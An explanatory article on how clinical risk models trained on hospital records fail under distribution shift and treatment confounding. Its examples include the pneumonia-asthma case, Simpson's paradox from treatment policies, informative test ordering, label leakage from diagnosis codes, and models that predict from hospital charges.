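# Distribution shift and counterfactual failure in clinical prediction models trained on hospital records

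## What hospital records contain and how a risk model is built from them

A clinical prediction model is a formula or learned program that uses a patient's data to estimate a risk, such as that of dying in hospital, developing sepsis, or having a heart attack in the next ten years. Researchers increasingly build these models from electronic health records, the digital files of measurements, test orders, diagnoses, treatments and notes that hospitals keep for care and billing. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) report that there are more than 400 models for diagnosing a single lung disease and more than 600 for predicting the course of covid-19, but that very few models reach routine use.

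Hospital records show patients as doctors tested and treated them, so a model trained on these records can learn a hospital's practices along with the disease. Its predictions can then fail when the hospital, the period or the treatment changes. Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Counterfactual failure is a narrower problem, in which predictions that are accurate for patients under past care are wrong for the treatment decision a doctor uses them to make.

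### One stay in the record

MIMIC-IV is a research database drawn from the records of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, covering 431,231 hospital stays between 2008 and 2019. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) plots one of those stays to show what the database holds. The patient entered intensive care after a cardiac arrest, moved to a general ward, had an operation, returned to intensive care as planned, and eventually went home.

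Temperature readings come much more often early in the intensive care stay than later because staff were holding the patient's temperature at a target, a treatment that required close measurement. The spacing of the readings therefore reflects a treatment decision rather than a change in the patient's body. Once the patient leaves intensive care, the frequent vital sign readings stop, while laboratory results continue through the whole hospital stay.

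Laboratory results also reflect both the patient's condition and a decision by staff. A potassium value measures the blood, but it exists only because somebody ordered the test, and the order is a separate entry with its own date and time. The contents of a record depend on the attention of staff more than one might expect. Lauritsen, Thiesson and colleagues (2021), in *The Framing of machine learning risk prediction models*, sampled Danish ward records at regular intervals and found no heart rate in about 37% of the samples. When they sampled instead at the times staff had chosen to assess the patient, heart rate was never missing.

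The database records the drugs ordered and the drugs given in separate tables. On day five the Boston patient had two active prescriptions for heparin, a blood thinner, one for 1,000 units and one for 1,600 to 3,500 units. The doses the patient received are in the second table, which staff update by scanning the barcodes on the wristband and the drug. The hospital introduced scanning between 2014 and 2016, so for earlier ward stays the database has prescriptions but no scanned doses.

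Hospital records also contain written reports, including radiologists' reports on scans and a discharge summary that describes the stay. After discharge, trained coders read the signed notes and assign up to 39 diagnosis codes per stay for billing, though nobody has much incentive to get their order exactly right. A code for pneumonia therefore records a coder's interpretation of a clinician's written opinion. Because coders work from the finished notes, a model meant to run on the second day of a stay cannot use that stay's codes. Bedside measurements can also be delayed. Each has two recorded times, the time it refers to and the time at which staff validated it, and a program running live may have to wait for the later one.

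### From stays to a model

Cohen, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance*, used a fairly typical procedure. They began with the more than 40,000 intensive care patients in MIMIC-III, the predecessor of MIMIC-IV. They excluded patients prescribed antibiotics before intensive care, patients admitted for planned surgery, stays shorter than four hours or longer than twenty days, and anyone who developed sepsis in the first four hours. After these and other exclusions, they had between 737 and 1,861 admissions to train on, depending on how they dated the onset of sepsis. Each exclusion has a sensible reason, but together they mean that the model describes a small and rather particular group.

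The researchers next choose a prediction time, the moment at which the model produces its estimate. Cohen and colleagues set one at every hour of the stay. The predictors, together called X, can include any information recorded up to that moment. Cohen and colleagues used 38 raw variables, such as age, heart rate, blood acidity and time since admission, plus 75 that they derived from them. The outcome label Y equals 1 if the event happens within a stated window after the prediction time (six hours in their main analysis) and 0 otherwise. The treatment variable A equals 1 for patients who receive the treatment in question and 0 for the rest. Many models leave out A, although it can change Y.

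Training a model means searching for a function of X that approximates P(Y = 1 | X), the proportion of patients with predictors X who go on to have the outcome. Cohen and colleagues trained on 85% of the patients and held out the other 15% for testing.

The label Y is close to a recorded fact when the outcome is death. For sepsis, which is organ failure brought on by an infection, researchers compute the label from other entries because no single entry in hospital records settles who truly had it. Under the widely used Sepsis-3 definition, a patient has sepsis if there is a suspected infection and a rise of at least two points in SOFA, a score of organ failure. Researchers usually count an infection as suspected if staff took a culture and then gave an antibiotic within 72 hours, or gave an antibiotic and then took a culture within 24 hours.

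Two of the three ingredients are therefore clinicians' decisions. A patient with failing organs and an infection that nobody suspected gets Y = 0. Antibiotics are both a treatment for the infection and part of the evidence that there was one, so part of A is built into Y.

The definition does not fix the moment of onset either. Researchers variously use the rise in the organ score, the first sign of suspicion, or whichever came earlier. And there are rival definitions. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, applied three of them to the same 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts. Sepsis-3 gave 5,832 cases, or 2.9%. The definition behind American hospital quality reporting gave 2,366, and the one that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention designed for surveillance gave 3,881. (The choice also moves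 a model's measured accuracy.)

Definitions also change over time. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* that the move from Sepsis-2 to Sepsis-3 replaced signs of inflammation with signs of organ failure, and so changed which patients are labelled as having sepsis. SOFA, the organ failure score used in Sepsis-3, now has a successor, SOFA-2. *A Comparative Evaluation of SIRS, NEWS2, SOFA, and the Novel SOFA-2 Score*, a study of 516 emergency patients in Chongqing, still uses the old pairing of antibiotic and culture to identify suspected infection.

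### Measuring how good the predictions are

In an invented example, three of ten patients develop sepsis. Model 1 gives each of the ten patients a risk, and Model 2 doubles each of those risks.

| Patient | Developed sepsis | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 49% | 98% |
| 2 | no | 46% | 92% |
| 3 | yes | 44% | 88% |
| 4 | no | 41% | 82% |
| 5 | no | 30% | 60% |
| 6 | no | 27% | 54% |
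| 7 | no | 23% | 46% |
| 8 | yes | 18% | 36% |
| 9 | no | 14% | 28% |
| 10 | no | 8% | 16% |

The most commonly quoted measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the chance that a model scores a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Three patients with sepsis and seven without make 21 pairs of one patient with sepsis and one without. Model 1 scores the patient with sepsis higher in 15 of those pairs, so its AUROC is 15/21, or 0.71. Model 2 doubles every score from Model 1, which doesn't change their order, so its AUROC is also 0.71.

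Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies, and Model 1 is better calibrated than Model 2. Model 1's risks add up to 3.0 expected cases, and three patients developed sepsis. Its top four patients have an average risk of 45%, and two of them fell ill. The other six average 20%, and one fell ill. This is about as close as the match can be with ten patients. Model 2 predicts six cases, twice the number that occurred. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, give a more extreme example using a real model for ovarian cancer. Dividing all of its probabilities by 100 leaves the AUROC unchanged, but even a woman at extremely high risk would then fall below any sensible cut-off for major surgery.

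Two more measures need a cut-off, the risk at which staff act, which is 40% in this example. Model 1 flags four patients, two of whom develop sepsis. Its sensitivity, the share of true cases that it flags, is 2 out of 3 (67%). Its positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who are true cases, is 2 out of 4 (50%). Model 2 flags seven patients, including the same two true cases, so it has the same sensitivity but a lower positive predictive value of 2 out of 7 (29%).

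Using a risk cut-off of t means accepting up to (1 − t)/t false alarms for each true one. At 40%, that is three false alarms for every two true ones. Model 1 stays within that limit, but Model 2 produces five for every two, so a ward using it would get more false alarms than its staff had been willing to accept.

Positive predictive value also depends heavily on how common the outcome is. At the cut-off that best balanced missed cases against false alarms, the model that Dutta and colleagues tested identified 82.4% of Sepsis-3 cases, but only 11.4% of the visits it flagged were true cases. Its output runs from 0 to 100 and is easy to misread, because a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk.

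### What a test can reveal

A model tends to perform best on the patients it was trained on, so researchers test it on other patients. Their choice of test patients determines which faults they can find.

Testing a model on a randomly held-out share of patients reveals little besides overfitting, where the model has fitted chance patterns in its training patients. The held-out patients had the same doctors, machines and ordering habits as the training patients, so a model that has learned those habits will still score well. Collins and colleagues object to calling the two portions independent, and they advise against the random split in most cases. If there are few patients, both portions are too small to be useful, and if there are very many, there is hardly any overfitting to find. Collins and colleagues prefer methods that reuse all the data, such as cross-validation, in which each portion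 is used in turn as the test set.

Neither method detects a badly chosen prediction time. Lauritsen and colleagues used cross-validation on 19,976 Danish admissions and framed the same sepsis problem in several ways. In one version, they set the prediction time at twelve hours before onset, or at a random time for patients who never had sepsis, and the best model reached an AUROC of 0.906. With a prediction every six hours, the best result was 0.756. The higher figure is useless in practice because clinicians don't know when sepsis is twelve hours away. The twelve-hour version also wrongly linked higher blood oxygen to sepsis.

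Testing on later patients from the same place shows whether a model still works after changes in patients, practice and record-keeping. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, describe how EuroSCORE, which predicts death after heart surgery, performed on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011. Actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8% while the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. The AUROC showed no steady decline, so anyone watching only that number would have missed the growing overprediction. A later test at the same hospital cannot expose a local habit that has stayed the same throughout.

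To test a model in a new setting, researchers have to go to another hospital, where doctors, equipment, patients and coding may all differ at once. This is a much harder test, but if the model fails, researchers can't tell from the failure alone which difference caused it. Butler and colleagues imagine a sepsis model that fails at a second hospital because the monitoring equipment is different. Statistically reweighting the patients does not help, because the problem is in the measurements. If the model succeeds, the result shows only that it worked at that hospital in that period. Testing at many sites is better. The developers of a British covid-19 model left out each of nine regions in turn, trained the model on the other eight and tested it on the one left out. The AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.77 every time.

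Internal validation usually means testing a model on the population that supplied its training data, and external validation means testing it on patients from another period or place. *The validation of prediction models deserves more recognition* (Mansmann and Ön, 2025) links internal validation to reproducibility and external validation to transportability. Both normally compare predictions with what happened to patients under the care they received, but how a treated patient would have fared without treatment is never observed.

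### Two questions behind one number

A doctor who sees a predicted risk of 8% can read it as the answer to either of two questions. One is how likely the outcome is for patients like this under usual care. This is the factual risk, P(Y = 1 | X), which ordinary training estimates. *Prediction meets causal inference* (van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues, 2020) explains that the estimate carries over to new patients only if the treatment policy, the rule or habit by which doctors decide who gets treated, stays similar to the one in the training data.

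The other question, which patients tend to ask, is what would happen under a given treatment or under none. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) gives the example "what is my risk if I take statins", compared with making no changes. In symbols, this risk is P(Yᵃ = 1 | X), where Yᵃ is the outcome that would follow if treatment A were set to the value a.

The two answers can differ widely. One pneumonia model, for example, rated patients with asthma as low-risk because they had received intensive care. QRISK3, a British score for heart attack and stroke, has a subtler form of this problem. Its developers started with people who were not taking statins and ignored any statins they began later. If a doctor reads the score as the risk without statins, it will be too low, and some patients who need the drug may not get it.

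Adding A to the list of predictors does not solve this. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) shows why with a cardiovascular model built on more than 400,000 patients in New Zealand. For a woman who smokes and takes blood pressure medication, the model gives a five-year risk of 11%. Changing the medication entry to "no" lowers the figure to 8%, but stopping the tablets would not protect her. The figure probably falls because doctors prescribed the drug to patients with past episodes of high blood pressure, which also raised their risk and which the model does not include. The 8% is P(Y = 1 | X, A = 0), the risk among people with her other predictors whom doctors had left untreated. Her decision depends on P(Y⁰ = 1 | X), the risk if everyone with those predictors went without the drug.

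## When effective treatment makes sick patients look low-risk

The pneumonia model that rated asthmatics as low-risk came out of a mid-1990s project at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper et al., 2005) cites an estimate that hospital care for the disease cost 18 to 28 times as much as outpatient care.

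In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) used records of 14,199 adults with pneumonia from 78 American hospitals, dating from 1987 and 1988. About 11% of these patients died. The records covered 46 findings, including age, breathing rate, blood tests and whether the patient had asthma. The researchers trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 of the patients and tested them on the other 4,352. For each model, they measured the percentage of patients predicted to survive who had died, and the results for all eight were within one percentage point of each other.

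One of the eight methods produced rules that a person could read. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) gives the example that a patient under 23 whose blood oxygen is above a certain level is at low risk. The program also produced a rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) recalls taking the rule to the doctors at the next project meeting. They considered asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, but they thought the pattern in the records was probably real.

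The rule affected the team's decision about whether to use neural networks in a clinical trial. The networks were the strongest candidates, with an AUROC of 0.86 on a second pneumonia dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted findings. But they had some 600 adjustable weights that nobody could easily interpret. They had surely learned the asthma pattern, since the rule program had found it. The team knew several ways to correct that pattern, but as Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, nobody could tell what else in the networks needed correcting. For example, pregnant women might also have received aggressive treatment and so looked safe to send home. The team chose logistic regression, which had also picked up the asthma pattern but had a single asthma weight that they could change by hand.

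Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues went back to the 14,199 patients with an additive model. It gives each patient a risk score (the logarithm of the odds of death) of the form

score = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a baseline, each fⱼ is the contribution of one finding, and each fᵢⱼ is the contribution of a pair of findings. Anyone can plot a contribution as a graph and redraw it. This model's AUROC was 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression's 0.843. It again predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma.

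It also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which the 1990s project had not noticed. In the same data, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) found in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* that the odds of death were 20% lower with a history of asthma and more than 30% lower with a history of chest pain. The team's worry about undiscovered patterns in the networks was therefore reasonable.

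### Why the asthmatics survived

The usual explanation for asthmatics' low risk is intensive care. Caruana and colleagues state that asthmatics with pneumonia usually went straight to an intensive care unit, where aggressive treatment brought their risk below everyone else's. In Caruana's later, more cautious account, the doctors thought that asthmatics were probably admitted at once, "possibly even" to intensive care. They also suggested that asthmatics may seek help sooner because they pay closer attention to their breathing.

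The records don't show whether intensive care explains why the asthmatics did better, because the 46 findings don't include whether a patient received it. Admission alone can't explain the difference, because every patient in the data was in hospital. Doctors may also have admitted asthmatics with pneumonia too mild to get other patients admitted, which would make the asthmatics in the data look healthier.

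If asthmatics survive because they arrive early, future asthmatics who arrive early will have the same advantage, whatever a model recommends. But if they survive because of intensive care, sending them home on a model's advice removes the treatment that made their predicted risk low. Caruana thinks both early arrival and intensive care contributed.

Either way, the project assumed, as Cooper and colleagues stated in 1997, that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. They had no data on patients treated at home. Randomly assigning patients to home or hospital would have tested the assumption, but they considered this unethical because it would have sent some very ill people home.

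### How a treatment policy can reverse the order of risk

For patients with findings x, the factual risk is an average of the risks under each treatment, weighted by the treatment policy:

P(Y = 1 | x) = Σₐ P(a | x) P(Y = 1 | x, a)

The treatment policy, P(a | x), is the share of patients with findings x who receive treatment a. The formula follows from splitting these patients by treatment and averaging the groups' death rates, weighted by group size. A model trained on recorded deaths estimates the left-hand side, so its predictions depend on the treatment policy even if it has no treatment variable.

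In an invented example, Hospital A gives intensive care to most asthmatics with pneumonia and to few other patients. Within each group, it chooses the recipients at random.

| Group | Deaths without intensive care | Deaths with intensive care | Share given intensive care | Recorded deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 20% | 6% | 90% | 7.4% |
| No asthma | 12% | 5% | 20% | 10.6% |

For asthmatics, the recorded rate is 0.9 × 6% + 0.1 × 20% = 7.4%. For the others it is 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 12% = 10.6%. Asthmatics die more often than other patients with intensive care and also without it, yet they die less often overall. (Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.)

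The general condition is simple. Let u be a group's risk without the treatment, b the amount by which the treatment lowers that risk, and p the share of the group that receives it. The group's recorded risk is then u − pb. If group 1 has a higher untreated risk than group 0, the recorded order reverses when

p₁b₁ − p₀b₀ > u₁ − u₀

The order of the two groups' death rates reverses only if treatment prevents enough extra deaths in the more vulnerable group to outweigh that group's extra risk. At Hospital A, intensive care prevents 12.6 deaths per 100 asthmatics and 1.4 per 100 other patients. The difference of 11.2 exceeds the asthmatics' 8 points of extra risk. If the hospital still gives intensive care to 20% of other patients, the order reverses when more than about 67% of asthmatics get it. It could not reverse if the hospital treated both groups at the same rate, because asthmatics do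 worse under either kind of care.

Suppose the hospital now has 100 patients with asthma, 100 without, and 100 intensive care places. If it gives the places to the group with the higher predicted risk, the patients without asthma, 25 patients die (20 with asthma and 5 without). If it gives them to the patients with asthma instead, 18 die (6 with asthma and 12 without). Testing the model on held-out patients from Hospital A would not reveal this problem, because its predictions of 7.4% and 10.6% exactly match the recorded death rates.

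### Attempts to repair the model

Deleting asthma from the model, the obvious repair, only partly corrects the underestimate. Suppose 10% of Hospital A's patients have asthma and asthma is the model's only predictor. Without it, the model predicts the overall death rate of about 10.3% for everyone. That is closer than 7.4% to an asthmatic's 20% risk without intensive care, but it is still only about half that risk.

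Some predictors in real models are correlated with asthma. Caruana and colleagues point out that if researchers remove a finding and train the model again, the contributions of correlated findings change. Suppose that 80% of Hospital A's asthmatics wheeze and 10% of its other patients do, and that wheezing has no effect of its own on treatment or survival. Recorded deaths are then 9.1% among patients who wheeze and 10.5% among those who don't. A model trained without asthma will learn that wheezing is protective, although without intensive care the death rates would be 15.8% for patients who wheeze and 12.2% for those who don't. This is the same error the model made with asthma, but it is harder to recognise because a doctor might not find a small wheezing effect surprising.

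Setting the asthma contribution to zero in the finished model avoids the retraining. Caruana and colleagues centre each contribution on zero across the training patients, so removing one does not bias the overall average. Zero is still the wrong value if asthma raises the risk.

They also suggest having an expert redraw the asthma graph so that asthma adds to the risk. Caruana prefers this kind of editing to deleting variables, and it at least puts the two groups in the right order. But the expert also has to decide how far to move the line. In Hospital A's records, an asthmatic's odds of death are 0.67 times those of another patient. Without intensive care, the ratio would be 1.83, and an expert who knows only that asthma is dangerous has no reason to choose that number. The baseline risk of death for other patients also needs correcting, from 10.6% to 12%. An expert can correct only the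 patterns that look wrong. Even a perfect correction would look like a mistake in an ordinary test, because the model would predict a 20% risk of death for a group in which 7.4% died.

Another approach is to drop the treated patients and train on the rest. This works at Hospital A, where untreated asthmatics have a death rate of 20% and other untreated patients 12%, which are the correct estimates of risk without treatment. But it discards 90% of the data on asthmatics.

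It works only because Hospital A chooses at random within each group, which real doctors do not do. Suppose doctors withhold intensive care from the mildest tenth of asthmatics, whose risk without it is 5%. Training on untreated patients then gives a risk of 5% for all asthmatics, a worse estimate than the original 7.4%. If every asthmatic received intensive care, there would be no untreated asthmatics to learn from. This would violate positivity, the condition that every kind of patient had some chance of each treatment.

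Dropping asthmatics from the training data, which the 1990s team also considered, keeps the model from learning the false pattern. But the model then has no information about asthmatics, so if a doctor uses it for one, it will predict that patient's risk as if they didn't have asthma.

Adding patients treated at home does not remove the problem. In 2005, Cooper and colleagues filled a gap in the earlier data by using 2,287 patients from five institutions, including some treated at home. But doctors had decided who went home, and the predictors were findings available before that decision. Each prediction therefore still averaged the outcomes of similar patients, whether doctors had chosen to treat them at home or in hospital.

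### Treatment as censoring

A more careful approach is to treat an intervention as censoring, the statistical term for a record that stops before the outcome of interest can be seen. If a patient receives intensive care on day two and survives, the record ends on day two, and the outcome without intensive care is treated as unknown. This keeps the information from before the treatment, which dropping the patient would throw away. In its basic form, though, the approach requires a similar condition, that among patients with the same recorded findings, those who get treated are no sicker than those who do not. This condition can easily fail because doctors often act on things that never reach the record, such as how a patient looks.

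In *Learning (Predictive) Risk Scores in the Presence of Censoring due to Interventions*, Dyagilev and Saria (2015) used this idea to describe the problem and measured its effect in a simulated flu. Half of the patients tended to develop a rising temperature and the other half a rising white blood cell count. A patient died on reaching the top of either scale, unless treatment came first and returned the patient to a mild state. The researchers trained logistic regression on 1,000 patients and tested it on another 1,000 under various treatment policies.

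| Treatment in training | Treatment in testing | AUROC of logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.974 |
| High temperature, 10% chance | High temperature, 10% chance | 0.978 |
| High temperature, 10% chance | None | 0.963 |
| High temperature, 30% chance | None | 0.769 |
| High temperature, 30% chance | High white cell count, 30% chance | 0.510 |

The disease was the same in every row. The policy shift hardly mattered when patients had a 10% chance of treatment. At 30%, the model had learned that feverish patients were at fairly low risk, and its predictions were close to guessing once treatment moved to the other half of the patients.

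Dyagilev and Saria's own remedy is to train a score on pairs of patient states, where a clinician or a guideline has judged which state is more severe. The label no longer comes from the later outcome, and the method does not model the censoring. In the simulation, the two versions of this score stayed between 0.973 and 0.996 in all five rows.

The result is strong, but the simulation favoured the method. The researchers generated the comparisons from temperature and white cell count, the same two measurements that determined who would die. On real sepsis data, they took the comparisons from guideline stages. These depend partly on whether the record includes a mention of sepsis or a diagnosis code for infection, so the labels still reflect clinicians' judgements. The score also only ranks patients, so it could place an asthmatic above another patient but could not give the asthmatic's risk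 at home as a probability, such as 20%.

### Steps at round numbers

The same arithmetic applies when the finding is a measurement, rather than a yes-or-no finding like asthma, and doctors start treatment at a fixed value. Suppose untreated risk rises smoothly with a blood test result and doctors treat everyone above 5. P(a | x) then jumps at 5, and if the treatment works, the recorded risk drops there. If doctors follow the threshold only loosely, the recorded risk forms a hump instead, rising towards the threshold and falling after it.

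*Death by Round Numbers and Sharp Thresholds* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2022) reported such steps and reversals in four datasets. In the 2025 version, Lengerich and colleagues use additive models to search for them automatically. They find steps by testing whether a curve with a jump fits the recorded outcomes better than one with a straight line in place of the jump, and reversals by looking for points where a rising curve starts to fall.

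In the old pneumonia data, risk jumps as systolic blood pressure falls below 80 mmHg, but it is lower for patients whose creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys normally clear, is above 5 mg/dL. That level indicates advanced kidney trouble, so nobody would expect it to lower risk.

The other three datasets are successive releases of the Boston intensive care records, so they show how these patterns changed over time. Jumps in risk at ages 50, 55 and 60 became smoother, though one at 80 remained. The creatinine reversal grew stronger. In the newest release, risk is highest at moderately raised values of 3 to 5 mg/dL and then falls sharply, while use of continuous dialysis rises steeply at 3 and again at 6. Sodium has a similar pattern in all three releases: risk starts to fall at 150 mEq/L, where staff give more water and electrolytes, and patients above 155 have a lower risk than patients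 at 145. A model that ranked patients by these risks could direct care away from those with the most extreme values, who may need it most.

Lengerich and colleagues suggest that doctors could save more lives by extending the treatment to patients just below the threshold. The curves alone are weak evidence for this. Dialysis may do less good, or more harm, in people with milder kidney trouble. People on long-term dialysis can also live with creatinine levels that would signal a sudden collapse in kidney function in someone else. Some steps in the curves may come from sparse data or from the method's decision trees, which build curves out of steps, although the researchers repeat the fit on resampled data to see which steps are uncertain. In the 2022 version, they wrote that round-number thresholds lead to statistically suboptimal decisions. In the 2025 version, they are more careful and accept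 that showing a causal link would need studies that follow patients forward in time. The curves are more convincing as a warning about the models, because an accurate model of recorded deaths will reproduce the reversals whatever caused them.

### The asthma rule is true

One could object that nothing was wrong with the asthma rule. Asthmatics in the data did die less often, and a model that predicted otherwise would have been less accurate.

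The objection is correct for predictions about usual care. Caruana gives the example of an insurer deciding how much money to set aside for patients who will survive. The insurer does not decide who gets intensive care, so it should use the lower risk estimate for asthmatics. The company that collected the pneumonia data did so mainly to compare hospitals' death rates after adjusting for how ill their patients were, which also requires predictions under usual care.

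The rule misleads when someone uses it to decide whether to give that care, because the decision requires knowing the patient's risk under each option. Estimating those risks from records requires further assumptions about how doctors chose treatments. Even the insurer's forecast would fail if the treatment policy changed. If Hospital A cut the share of asthmatics receiving intensive care to 20%, the same as for other patients, their death rate would rise from 7.4% to 17.2% with no change in the disease or the patients.

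## When a model predicts from doctors' decisions

Doctors' decisions affect both a model's predictors and the outcomes it predicts. A doctor who orders a blood test in the middle of the night has often seen something worrying, so a model can use the order as a sign of that worry, whatever the result.

### What a test order gives away

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, used the records of 669,452 patients treated at two Boston hospitals over one year in 2005 and 2006. For each of 272 common laboratory tests, they checked how well the order, its timing and the test result predicted whether the patient would be alive three years later.

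The main example is the white blood cell count, which can be too high during an infection or too low after cancer treatment. As expected, three-year survival was higher for patients with a normal count (94.3%) than for those with a low count (86.7%) or a high one (87.9%), but timing could reverse this pattern.

| When staff took the sample | Result | Three-year survival |
|---|---|---|
| 4 am | Normal | 85.4% |
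| 4 pm | Low | 93.0% |
| 4 pm | High | 91.4% |
| Less than a day after the previous count | Normal | 78.9% |
| At least a year after the previous count | Low | 97.4% |
| At least a year after the previous count | High | 95.3% |

The hour of a blood test does not itself affect the patient. Agniel and colleagues explain that doctors mostly see sick people at 4 am, and that they rarely repeat a blood count within a day unless they are concerned. But hospitals also routinely draw blood in the early morning so that results are ready for the ward round, as the review *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* points out. Some of the 4 am effect therefore comes from being a hospital inpatient. Adjusting for the clinical setting explained only part of the pattern.

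For 233 of the 272 tests, simply whether a patient had an order for the test was associated with survival, after adjustment for age, sex and race. Patients with an order were more likely to die for 211 of these tests, and blood gas tests had some of the strongest associations. For the other 22, patients with an order were less likely to die. These included cholesterol and prostate tests, which doctors at the two hospitals typically ordered at routine check-ups.

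Agniel and colleagues then compared timing with results, using pairs of consecutive tests. For 174 kinds of test, the timing, the result or each of them improved on a prediction from age, sex and race, and timing did better than the result for 118 of these. The results were still useful, since combining them with timing gave better predictions than either alone for 127 of the 174. The models were deliberately simple and used one kind of test at a time, so the comparison is weak evidence about a model that uses dozens of results together.

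A German model of that kind relied more on the test results. In *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues (2026) predicted complications in cancer patients from 39 routine blood tests. They chose routine tests to reduce the influence of doctors' suspicions, and filled in missing values so that the model had no record of which tests staff had ordered on a given day. The average AUROC was 0.734. A model given only the number and spacing of the test days scored well below that, at 0.649, but still achieved more than half of the full model's improvement over chance (0.5).

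A missing test can be as informative as an order. Doctors often measure something because they suspect it is abnormal, so the recorded values differ systematically from those they would have found in untested patients. This is called informative missingness. If S = 1 means that staff made a measurement O, then P(O | S = 1) differs from P(O | S = 0). If a researcher fills in missing values of lactate, a blood marker of poor circulation, with the average of the measured ones, healthy patients whom nobody thought to test will look sicker than they are.

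Testing sicker patients more often can also bias research before anyone trains a model. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic care. Patients in the sickest class they compared had laboratory results on about five times as many days as those in the healthiest, so a researcher who keeps only patients with plenty of data will mostly keep sick ones. According to the circadian review, researchers first attributed a daily rhythm in intensive care patients' blood glucose to the body clock, but it came at least partly from staff sampling sicker patients more often.

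### Suspicion, leakage and treatment

*Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) defines clinician-initiated data as entries that exist because a clinician chose to act, such as a non-routine test order, a prescription or a referral. The definition excludes routine orders and all test results, even results of non-routine tests.

Label leakage is a different fault. *A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care* (2023) describes it as the contamination of a model's inputs with information about the outcome. In hospital records, this happens when staff record a predictor after someone has recognised the condition or begun treating it, and the predictor therefore reveals the outcome.

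A single entry can cause both of these problems and a third. Suppose a doctor orders antibiotics at 3 pm for a patient who meets the definition of sepsis at 5 pm. The order is clinician-initiated. If a model uses it at 4 pm to predict sepsis, the label has leaked, because the doctor was already treating the infection. If the antibiotics work, they also make the patient less likely to die, as intensive care did for the asthmatics with pneumonia. Removing the order from the predictors would stop the leak but would not show how the patient would have fared without the antibiotics.

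Leakage is easiest to see when the predictor doesn't yet exist at prediction time. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) predicted death in hospital using only diagnosis codes from the same stay, which coders finalise after discharge. On the Boston records in MIMIC-IV, three kinds of model reached AUROCs between 0.971 and 0.976. The codes for cardiac arrest, brain death and an encounter for palliative care were among the most important.

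Ramadan and colleagues also reviewed 100 prediction studies that used MIMIC-III or MIMIC-IV. Of the 92 that predicted something within the same stay, 37 used such codes as predictors, although the documentation of both databases explains where the codes come from. The review does not show how much the models' accuracy depended on them. Some codes, such as those for diabetes, describe conditions that doctors would have known about at admission.

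Checking timestamps would catch those codes but not the 3 pm antibiotic order, which really is in the record at 4 pm. In *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should also choose a sign in the record that staff had recognised the problem, such as the first documented suspicion or the first relevant test order, and measure accuracy on predictions made before it. For an early version of the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial warning system, AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47 when researchers excluded predictions made after the first evidence of treatment planning, though an updated version did far better on a similar check. No such sign is perfect, because a doctor can worry for an hour before typing anything, so Yang and colleagues advise repeating the test with several signs.

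### Predicting from the hospital bill

If orders reflect so much of what doctors think, a model might do well without any measurements of the patient. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues tested this on 42.9 million admissions to 973 American hospitals between 2013 and 2018. They trained a neural network on the charges from the first day of each stay. Charges list the tests, drugs and procedures the hospital provided, but not test results, vital signs or notes. The network also had patient demographics and details of the admission, such as whether it was an emergency and the admitting doctor's specialty.

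The researchers compared its AUROCs with published figures for models that used full records.

| Outcome | First-day charges, demographics and admission details | Full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Long stay | 0.82 | 0.86 |

The comparison is indirect because the full-record figures come from another team's study of different patients at two hospitals. Some differences put the charges model at a disadvantage. Its data had dates but no times, so a patient who arrived at 11:30 pm contributed only half an hour of charges, while the full-record models had 24 hours of data. The other team also tuned its models to each hospital. But the charges model learned from far more patients. Charges also reflect more than clinicians' decisions, since a bill includes routine care as well as the tests that a worried doctor added.

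The results for death are further apart than Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues suggest by calling them close. An AUROC of 0.89 means that the model ranks 11 in every 100 pairs of patients wrongly, and 0.95 means that it ranks 5 wrongly, so using the full records removed more than half of the errors.

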